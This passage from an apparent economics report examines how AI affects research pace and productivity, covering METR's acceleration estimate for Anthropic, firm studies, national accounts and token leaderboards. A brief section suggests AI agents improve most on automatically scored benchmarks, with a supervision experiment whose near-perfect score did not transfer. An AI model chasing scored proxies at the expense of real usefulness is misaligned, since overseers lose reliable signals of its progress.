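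When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell from 1.9x to 1.4x, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the recent rise reflects that correction and 1.9x is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores are the better guide to its progress.

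METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then make the pace about 1.8 times the old one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found an acceleration in three of four measures across the industry and attributed it to these models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with rivals or had trained an unusually large model.

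Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the evidence was confidential and could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this. The missing analysis matters because the employment study had just identified human attention as a bottleneck.

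### From research output to progress

Better models need computing power as well as researchers, so progress should rise less than research output. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research grows with researcher output to the power 0.55 if computing power doesn't change. By this rule, research goes 1.77 times as fast with 2.83x output. With the estimates of 3.7x, 6.7x and 12.2x output for 45x code, it goes 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0 times as fast.

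The lowest of these matches METR's estimate, but the periods differ. METR's index covers the year from October 2025, and for most of that year Anthropic's engineers wrote 2.5 to 8 times as much code as in 2024. Models also take months to train, so if code written from July to September 2026 led to better models, little of the improvement would show in scores from October.

Cotra (2026), who is at METR but didn't work on the assessment, works backwards from the index in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well researchers use that power. If only researchers' use of the power improves faster, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those improvements takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If each matters about equally,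 the researchers' gain has to be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at perhaps 10x, which is near the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

By Kwa's method, doubling progress would take only about 3.5 times the researcher output. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about how much progress depends on people, and nobody outside the companies has the data to test them. So METR's 2x is compatible with anything from about 3.5 to 10 times the research output.

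### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Staff surveys have given higher figures than Anthropic's official estimates. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI helps staff as much as working four times as fast at everything would. METR (2026) had criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

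Anthropic's official position on how much AI speeds up its progress changed quickly. In April, it wrote that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace. In August, it wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress twice as fast as before, plausibly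 because of AI.

The difference between a true figure of 1.9x and one of 2.1x matters little in practice except for that threshold, and the evidence is far too uncertain to tell them apart.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI has automated some parts of the work while people remain involved.

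The two findings can both be true. A lab that automates much of its coding will gain little overall if its people still have to choose the experiments and check the results, much as human attention limits the agents at Anthropic.

New ideas may also be getting harder to find. If so, a lab needs more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and AI could do much of the work without speeding up progress.

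### Is a benchmark index an outcome?

A better model is an outcome for the engineers who wrote the code, since they can't guarantee that their changes will raise the model's scores. For Anthropic it is an output, like a release of accounting software, and for a customer it is an input. The index is therefore closer to a final outcome than lines of code are, but it doesn't measure whether anyone outside Anthropic gets more done.

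The index is also a proxy, and AI may make it a weaker one. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check. These are the tasks on which agents can run experiments by themselves, trying a change, reading the score and trying again. A lab that relies on agents may therefore improve most on what benchmarks measure and less on open-ended work. AI use would then raise the index faster than usefulness, and the index would fail Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate, as a count of pull requests can.

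One of Anthropic's own experiments shows the risk. AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem with a clear scoring scale. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

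There is also no reason to expect each point on the index to be worth the same to users, so gaining twice as many points in a year may not mean twice the benefit. Going from a model that finishes half of a bookkeeper's tasks to one that finishes nearly all of them might be worth far more than an equal rise in score at the bottom of the scale.

Revenue reflects what customers think more closely than the amount of code does. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Customers plainly found the models more useful, but revenue also depends on prices, rivals and how much computing power the company has to sell, so it can't show how much of the rise came from faster research.

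Some of Anthropic's work has a directly measurable outcome. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. That estimate is weak evidence of the job's worth, because nobody would have spent four years on it. The fall in errors is better evidence, and it would be just as good if Claude had needed only eight fixes.

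## Do the gains reach company results and national statistics?

Some of the gains reach company results and national statistics, but so far they look small. When software firms adopted coding agents, their engineers produced 20–30% more code, depending on the measure, but the number of features they finished rose by at most 12%, and possibly not at all. Most executives in a large survey published in early 2026 saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. Real output per hour in the United States is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but Federal Reserve economists think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Some of the benefit is also hard to measure, because revenue doesn't include gains that go to customers, and national accounts value the software that firms write for themselves at what it cost to write.

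### Finished features

Chen and Stratton's study of Jellyfish's customers goes furthest in tracing how the extra code affects the firm. The early version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and Jellyfish summarised the findings as faster coding, no apparent loss of quality, and business outcomes that hadn't caught up. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

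The business results come from Jira, a program teams use to list their work. An "issue" is one job on the list, which a team normally marks as resolved once the code is in live use. An "epic" groups the issues that make up a whole project or feature. Chen and Stratton counted how many issues and epics each firm resolved and how many people it employed. They didn't measure revenue or profit.

| Measure | Change after adopting AI assistants | Change after adopting AI agents |
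|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be zero) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be zero) | +23% |
| Issues and epics resolved | small rise (could be zero) | small rise (could be zero), at most 12% |
| Total employment | no significant change | no significant change, at most a 2.9% fall |

Firms might have been resolving the same number of issues but making each one bigger. To check, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time didn't change.

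The study does not rule out a gain of 5% or even 10% in finished work, which would easily pay for the tools at most firms. It shows that any such gain is smaller than the gain in code, partly because of reviews. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This complicates the early finding on quality, since customers may see no more faults than before only because reviewers now spend more time catching them.

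Jellyfish calls shipped features a business outcome, but for the company they are an output, like releases. Even if the number of shipped features had risen by the full 30%, the study couldn't have shown whether customers were better off.

Engineers also didn't move on to the more valuable work some managers had hoped for. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton used the text of about 17 million Jira issues to sort tasks by whether AI could easily help with them. Tasks that were mostly coding and needed little knowledge of the company made up 54% of an engineer's work before AI, and AI raised that share by one percentage point. The data cover Copilot and Cursor, so agents may have changed the mix differently.

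A later Jellyfish comparison is more favourable. Arcolano's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* grouped more than 700 companies by the share of their engineers who regularly used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Companies where at least 75% of engineers did shipped 56% more epics per 100 engineers than companies where fewer than 25% did. The median epic contained six tasks in every group, and each took 25% less work at the companies that used AI most.

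If engineers everywhere spent the same share of their time on epics, 25% less work per epic would allow only 33% more epics (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33). The rest of the 56% gain may come from engineers at the heavy users having more time for new features, perhaps because their companies are younger and have less old code to maintain. Chen and Stratton compared how firms changed after adoption, which removes lasting differences of this kind, so their smaller estimate is the better guide to what AI caused.

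### What executives and company accounts show

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of firms, asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity. On average, executives expected AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the following three years and to cut employment by 0.7%.

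Executives have to guess how their firms would have done without AI, a difficulty they share with METR's developers, who misjudged their own speed. An executive could easily miss a gain of a few per cent among the year's changes in prices, staff and customers. The survey also came too early to reflect much use of the agents that spread through firms during 2026.

Company accounts don't rely on people's own estimates of the gains. In *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues matched survey answers on AI use with the accounts of more than 12,000 European firms. Productive firms tend to adopt new technology first, so to isolate AI's effect, the researchers predicted each firm's AI use from that of similar American firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% and found no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium-sized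 and large firms saw most of the benefits. The estimate relies on the assumption, which is hard to check, that American firms' AI use is connected to European firms' productivity only through European firms' AI use.

A 4% gain for the firm is much smaller than the gains on single tasks in experiments. Imas gives two reasons in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Experiments give people a tool, whereas employees in an ordinary workplace decide whether to use it, and those who would gain most may not use it. AI also speeds up only some of the tasks in a job.

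### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, the gains might show up in their pay or hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software development, accounting and teaching. Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the margins of error excluded changes of more than 1%.

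Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in Denmark's 37-hour week. The researchers estimated that only 3–7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. A worker who became 3% more productive would therefore earn perhaps 0.1–0.2% more, far too little for the study to detect.

The result is weak evidence of how much the workers achieved, because someone who uses the spare hour to answer more customers has the same recorded pay and hours as someone who uses it to take a break. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when most users had chatbots but not agents.

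Records of existing staff also leave out people whom firms never hire. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford University, cites evidence that employment has fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, notably software development and customer service. Unemployment among new American graduates rose 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, and SIEPR thinks the rise may be partly due to AI.

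### Why revenue is an imperfect outcome

Revenue reflects customers' benefit better than a count of features does, because someone has to be willing to pay. But revenue can change without a matching change in customers' benefit.

Some of the revenue a company gains comes from its rivals. Suppose the accounting company uses agents to add a feature, and 200 shops switch to it from a competitor that charged the same $500 a year. The company gains $100,000 a year and the competitor loses the same amount. The shops gain only the improvement over their old program, which may be small. A researcher comparing the two companies sees the revenue gap between them widen by $200,000, although total spending on accounting software hasn't changed. The 4% estimate for Europe could be too high for the same reason, if some of the adopters' sales came from firms that didn't adopt.

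Revenue also arrives later than the costs. A feature that the accounting company ships in October may not affect its yearly renewals until the following autumn, but the company pays for the tokens right away, so AI can make its accounts look worse before they look better.

Finally, customers may receive the gain as lower prices. Suppose the accounting company and all its rivals use agents to cut their costs, and competition pushes the yearly price from $500 to $400. With 1,000 customers, the company's revenue falls from $500,000 to $400,000. If it keeps the same staff, revenue per employee falls by 20%, and a study that relied on revenue would find that AI had made the company less productive, even though customers pay $100,000 less for the same software.

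Growth in developer employment may be a sign that customers are getting more software. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that the number of developer jobs reached a record after three years of AI use. If firms had used AI only to make the same amount of software more cheaply, they would have needed fewer developers. The growth could come from customers buying more software as it gets cheaper or better, or from a rush to build AI products.

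### How national accounts count software

Since the late 1990s American statisticians have counted software that a firm uses for more than a year as an investment, as they do a building or a lorry. To value software that a firm buys, they can use the price it paid. Software that a firm writes for its own use, called "own-account" software, has no price, so they add up what it cost to make, mostly programmers' pay.

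Suppose the accounting company spends $1 million a year on programmers who build ten internal billing and support systems. With agents, it can build ten systems for $500,000, including tokens. Its measured investment falls by half, although it gets the same systems.

Statisticians then adjust for price to find real investment. For own-account software, they often have to build the price index from costs too. If the index follows programmers' pay, which rose 3%, measured real investment falls to $500,000 / 1.03 ≈ $485,000, a drop of about 51%. An index that tracked the cost of a finished system would halve, and real investment would correctly stay the same.

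The error is just as large if the company keeps spending $1 million and finishes 20 systems. The cost hasn't changed, so an index based on pay shows real investment falling by 3% even though it has doubled. Governments made the same error when they valued public services at their cost. The error eventually shrinks if the new systems help the company sell more, because those sales are recorded in the accounts as usual.

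Price indexes matter even more for AI services themselves. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. It estimates that the industry's real production grew by more than 2,000% a year, after adjusting for better chips, better algorithms and the falling price of a model of given ability. Spending rose about 2.4-fold a year and real production about 21-fold, so the implied price fell by roughly 89% a year (2.4 / 21 ≈ 0.11). A statistician who assumed a constant price would miss nearly nine-tenths of the year's production.

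A 21-fold rise in AI production doesn't mean that users are 21 times better off, because the extra answers people ask for when the price falls are usually worth less to them, as with Cadillac tasks.

National accounts mostly leave out free software and unpaid time. If volunteers use agents to improve an open-source program, its users benefit but nobody pays, so GDP (the total value of what an economy produces) doesn't change. GDP can even fall when a free tool replaces a paid service. A person who pays an accountant $200 to complete a tax return adds $200 to consumer spending. If the same person does the return at home with a free chatbot, that $200 disappears from the accounts, which also don't count any hour saved by not visiting an office. If the person spends the $200 on something else, the accounts include that purchase but not the free tax return.

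### The latest American figures

Real output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in six years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace continued for four quarters. Hours worked didn't change, so the whole rise came from higher real output.

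The bureau had also raised the figure a lot within a month. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate, 3.6%, in November. For manufacturing, the bureau lowered its estimate from a 0.3% rise to a 0.5% fall. Growth over a whole year is steadier, and the bureau revised it only from 2.1% to 2.4%.

| Period | Growth in real output per hour, per year |
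|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

The extra 0.8 points a year since 2019 have made real output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. Some of this gain came before firms had much generative AI to use, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

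Investment in AI also raises GDP without making anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the economy without the boom. Building data centres alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't add to American GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices has made people richer, so they spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

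These simulations leave out any effect of AI on productivity. Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, sees early signs of such an effect "if you squint" but calls them debatable and not large. Higher demand can also raise productivity for a while without better technology, as when shops serve more customers with the same staff.

A real effect would be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose half of all workers use AI, each saves 3% of their hours, as the Danish users reported, and they put all the saved time into equally useful work. Real output per hour would be about 1.5% higher. If this built up over three years, it would add about 0.5 points a year to growth. By comparison, the bureau revised one year's growth by 0.3 points, and growth differed by 0.8 points between the last two business cycles.

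Productivity growth alone doesn't show whether workers are better off, and they haven't received much of the recent gain. Hourly pay rose only 0.7% more than consumer prices over the year, while real output per hour rose 2.4%. Workers' pay made up 52.7% of the value of what businesses produced in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) describes the same gap.

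### A delay or a small total?

Economists have seen weak effects from a promising technology before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." From the mid-1990s, American productivity grew about twice as fast as before for roughly a decade, and most economists gave computers much of the credit.

*AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026), an opinion article, applies the remark to AI and predicts that the gains will appear only when companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. The comparison with computers shows that a delay is possible. But computers are an easy example to choose now that they have succeeded, and many heavily promoted technologies never led to a productivity boom.

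Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms need to reorganise work, train staff and collect data before a major technology pays off. These are investments, but national accounts don't record most of them as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first and rises above it later, when firms benefit from the uncounted investments, so its graph is shaped like a J.

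Suppose the accounting company's staff work 100 hours and produce $10,000 of real output. When agents arrive, staff spend 10 of those hours learning to use the agents and redesigning how reviews work, and real output falls to $9,000. Measured productivity drops 10%, although the company has gained better ways of working. Two years later, staff are back to 100 hours of ordinary work and produce $11,500. Measured productivity is now 15% higher than at the start. Measuring from the low point gives a 28% rise (11,500 / 9,000 ≈ 1.28), which overstates the technology's benefit, just as the earlier drop understated it.

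For computers, the researchers estimated that counting the missing investment would have made American productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. They measured productivity as real output relative to both labour and capital.

The European company accounts give the theory some support, since the gains from AI were larger at firms that also invested more in training and in software and data. But a J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, because it predicts a better one later. The explanation is more convincing if firms can show what they are spending on reorganisation than if they have bought AI subscriptions and changed nothing else.

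Daron Acemoglu argues that the total may simply be small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Anthropic's estimate from Claude chats, which in this case becomes

gain in productivity = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 19.9% of work and that 23% of this would be worth handing to AI within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs, since labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks. The resulting productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% in total over ten years.

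Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's middle estimate, published the same year, was far higher, at about 0.7 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both papers used the same formula with different inputs. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small differences in them can produce a large difference in the result. If AI could help with twice as much work as Acemoglu assumed, twice the share of that work were worth automating, and each task saved twice as much, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5.3%.

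Acemoglu's inputs come from the first generation of chatbots and coding assistants, and agents can now do whole jobs that those tools could only help with. Like Anthropic's estimate, his formula leaves out work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Both points suggest a total larger than 0.66%. But how much work AI affects depends on what firms do with the technology, and Carollo and colleagues found that most were still doing little with it.

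## Should people and AI services be judged by outputs or by outcomes?

Judging by outcomes is better when they arrive quickly and depend mostly on the person or service being judged. That is true of some AI services, such as those that answer routine support questions, but of few individual employees. Paying people by an outcome they barely control largely rewards luck, while paying them by a count of outputs gets the employer more of whatever is counted. Economists have studied this choice for half a century, and in 2026 several large technology companies ran into the same problem with AI tokens.

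### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001) sums up the essay's argument as "you get what you pay for" in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, and adds newer cases. In one, the American retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992.

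Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a central bank relies on it to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to all kinds of measures, usually in the wording that *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The relationship breaks down because people change what they do. The Uber engineers, for example, met their targets for pull requests by making each one smaller.

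### What a one-sided bonus costs

Neither Kerr nor Goodhart put a figure on the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Gibbons gives a simpler version, which fits the accounting company.

Suppose a programmer puts an amount of effort a₁ into new features and a₂ into reliability, and customers value the two equally. The value of the work is

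y = a₁ + a₂

and the effort costs the programmer

c = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

so each extra bit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The programmer is risk-neutral, which means that only average pay matters to them and not how much it varies. The total gain for the company and the programmer together is y − c. Pay only divides this gain between them.

The gain is largest when a₁ and a₂ are both 1, because there a little more effort on either task adds as much to the cost as to the value. The value is then 2, the cost is 1 and the gain is 1.

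Now suppose the company can count features but can't measure reliability, so it pays a salary plus a bonus of b per feature. The programmer sets a₁ to b and a₂ to zero, and the gain is b − ½b². This is largest when b is 1, but it is then only ½, half of what was attainable, because the programmer ignores reliability. Raising the bonus further reduces the gain. If b is 2, the programmer makes twice as many features as when b is 1, but their value and cost are both 2, so the gain is zero.

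Gibbons gives a general formula for the best bonus:

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the value of a unit of effort on each task, and g₁ and g₂ are how much that effort raises the measure. With this bonus, the contract secures a share of the attainable gain equal to cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) on a graph. In the example the arrows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the angle is 45 degrees and the share is 50%. If the company found a measure that gave reliability half as much credit as features, the second arrow would be (1, ½) and the share would rise to 90%, so an employer can gain a lot from a rough measure of the neglected task.

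The formula also applies to padding. Suppose a₂ is worthless activity that raises the count, such as splitting pull requests, and takes as much effort as real work. The best contract again achieves half of the attainable gain. But if padding takes the programmer a ninth of the effort (a₂²/18 instead of a₂²/2), the best bonus falls to a tenth of the value of a feature, and the contract achieves only a tenth of the gain. AI agents make many kinds of padding easier, so a count that was a tolerable basis for pay in 2020 may be a poor one now.

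A measure can also be a bad basis for pay even if it moves closely with value. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes every performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons explains Baker's reasoning with a division's earnings and the firm's share price, which are closely correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But a manager whose bonus depends on earnings still has a reason to neglect anything that pays off after this year.

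Gibbons's model assumes that people do nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and let the employer decide how to divide it. Any bonus on one task then draws all their attention to it. They prove that if an essential part of the job can't be measured, the best contract of this type is a flat fee, even for a risk-neutral contractor. This could explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such rewards, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

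The real effect is probably less extreme. A programmer who takes pride in reliable software won't neglect reliability for a small bonus. But the model suggests that a company that can measure some tasks well and others not at all may do better to pay a salary.

### Tokenmaxxing

Tokenmaxxing means using as many AI tokens as possible, for status or in the belief that more AI use means more work done. It is a good test of the theory because tokens are an input, and an employee can use millions of them without achieving anything.

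A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the top user used 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The real bill was probably lower, since AI providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*.

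The leaderboard came down two days after the press reported it. Meta told Fortune that the employee alone had decided to remove it, and the notice on the site gave the leak of its data as the reason. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), however, reports that Meta closed it over concern that it rewarded consumption instead of impact.

Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, was also created by employees. Some staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to move up the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway. The company ended the ranking in May 2026. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff. Neither ranking came with a bonus, so status and worry about reviews were enough to make employees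 treat the measure as a target.

Uber's case was mainly about cost. The company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a senior Uber executive said AI wasn't bringing clear productivity gains for its cost. The overspending alone doesn't show a lack of clear gains, because a company can also exceed its budget when a tool is more useful than expected.

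LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, surveyed its audience about measuring the impact of AI by token use. Of those who answered, 58% said their organisation did this, 57% called it an ineffective gauge of real value, and 19% called it effective. LeadDev's article doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a survey on AI management may not be typical. Still, many organisations seem to be using a measure that much of their staff distrusts.

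These cases support the theory's main point, since people raised the number without doing more useful work. But the evidence for padding comes from employees talking to reporters, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 60 trillion tokens were wasted.

Meta and Uber may also be unusual. *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, by 龙, describes in Chinese the research firm SemiAnalysis's interviews with more than 50 companies. It reports that SemiAnalysis thinks the press greatly exaggerated the problem and that bad incentives and loose management caused the extreme cases. Among customers of the payments company Ramp, the top 1% of firms spend about $90,000 per employee a year on AI, while the median firm spends $136. Most of the firms that SemiAnalysis interviewed now cap AI spending, with limits ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars per person a month.

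### The defence of usage targets

People who defend the targets argue that staff have to learn to use AI before it can help them, and that most won't bother without a push. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that token rankings didn't sound healthy, but that "humans are rigid in how they do things" and need an incentive to try something new. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive", and advised, "Keep doing it. No limit."

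The engineer's tokens roughly double what he costs Meta, so the spending pays for itself only if he produces at least twice as much value. If he produced five times as much, Meta would get 2.5 times as much value per dollar. But Bosworth may have meant speed, which tends to rise more than value. If the engineer produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value, as was typical in METR's survey, Meta would at best break even and at worst get 30% less per dollar than before.

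It is also unclear what the 5x to 10x gain is measured against. The engineer, whom Bosworth calls his best, was probably well ahead of colleagues before using AI. Bosworth has published no figures to support the claim, and Meta, which develops AI models, benefits when people believe that heavy AI use is worthwhile. Even if the claim is true of this engineer, others who use as many tokens may not get the same results.

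The argument about learning is better than the one about a single star engineer, but it supports a different kind of target. To get everyone to try the tools, a company can ask each person to complete a few real tasks with them in the first month and then stop counting. Gibbons points out that a worker paid for reaching a threshold has no reason to continue after passing it. That is a flaw in a sales quota, but it suits a usage target because nobody gains by using the billionth token. A ranking has no threshold, so however many tokens one person uses, someone else has a reason to use more. Ankit Jain, a software founder whom LeadDev interviewed, blames the failure on letting "an onboarding metric be used for performance-management".

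Amazon's newer guidance to its engineers, from October 2026, tries to keep measuring AI usage without making it a target. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the guidance calls usage metrics "deeply flawed" but lets managers use them with care, for instance to check whether teams that use AI heavily also achieve more. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI can say so, since this is "a finding, not a failing".

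But the memo behind the guidance also recommends looking at the tenth of teams that use AI least, according to Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*. Neely, a consultant, worries that an engineer who honestly reports that AI doesn't help will end up in the group that managers are watching, and may decide it is safer to run a few pointless prompts. Amazon reports that usage currently correlates well with the outcomes that matter to it, but Baker's argument applies here too. The correlation may exist because capable engineers adopt new tools early, in which case pushing others to use more tokens would not make them more capable.

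### The case for judging people by outputs

Employers have strong reasons not to judge people by outcomes, even though counting inputs and outputs easily goes wrong.

The most important problem with judging employees by outcomes, such as renewals of the accounting software, is that employees don't control them. According to *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007), measures that depend on things outside an employee's control expose the employee to risk, while narrower measures reduce the risk but distort what the employee does. Most people dislike such risks, so a company that tied programmers' pay to renewals would have to pay more on average to get the same programmers.

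The standard model of this trade-off, which Gibbons also sets out, gives the best share of a worker's results to pay out as a bonus:

b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the part of the result that comes from luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder. If r and c″ are both 1, a measure with a variance of 0.25 justifies paying the worker 80% of the result. A variance of 4 justifies only 20%, which gives the worker little reason to care about the result.

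Luck matters less when there are many results to average. Suppose customers like 60% of the features that a good programmer builds. If the programmer builds five a year, chance will typically move the yearly success rate about 22 percentage points up or down. If a support service solves 60% of cases and handles 1,000 a month, chance will typically move its monthly rate by only about 1.5 points. An employer can therefore learn something about the service from one month's rate, but almost nothing about the programmer from a year's.

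If the risk argument were right, incentive pay should be rarer in jobs where results are more uncertain, but Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, found that the evidence for this was weak and often pointed the other way. Prendergast suggests that employers who know which tasks need doing assign them and check that people do them, while employers who don't know let workers choose and pay them by results. AI gives people many more tasks to choose from, which strengthens the case for judging them by outcomes, at least if they have real freedom to choose what they work on.

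People can also game outcomes, most simply by picking easy cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual surgeons' and hospitals' death rates for heart-bypass patients. The economist David Dranove and colleagues later found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, who did worse as a result. A programmer whose bonus depended on whether customers used their features would have a similar reason to ask for the popular features and leave the obscure tax rules to somebody else.

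Managers can also move outcomes from one period to another. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. Gibbons reports that they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the company.

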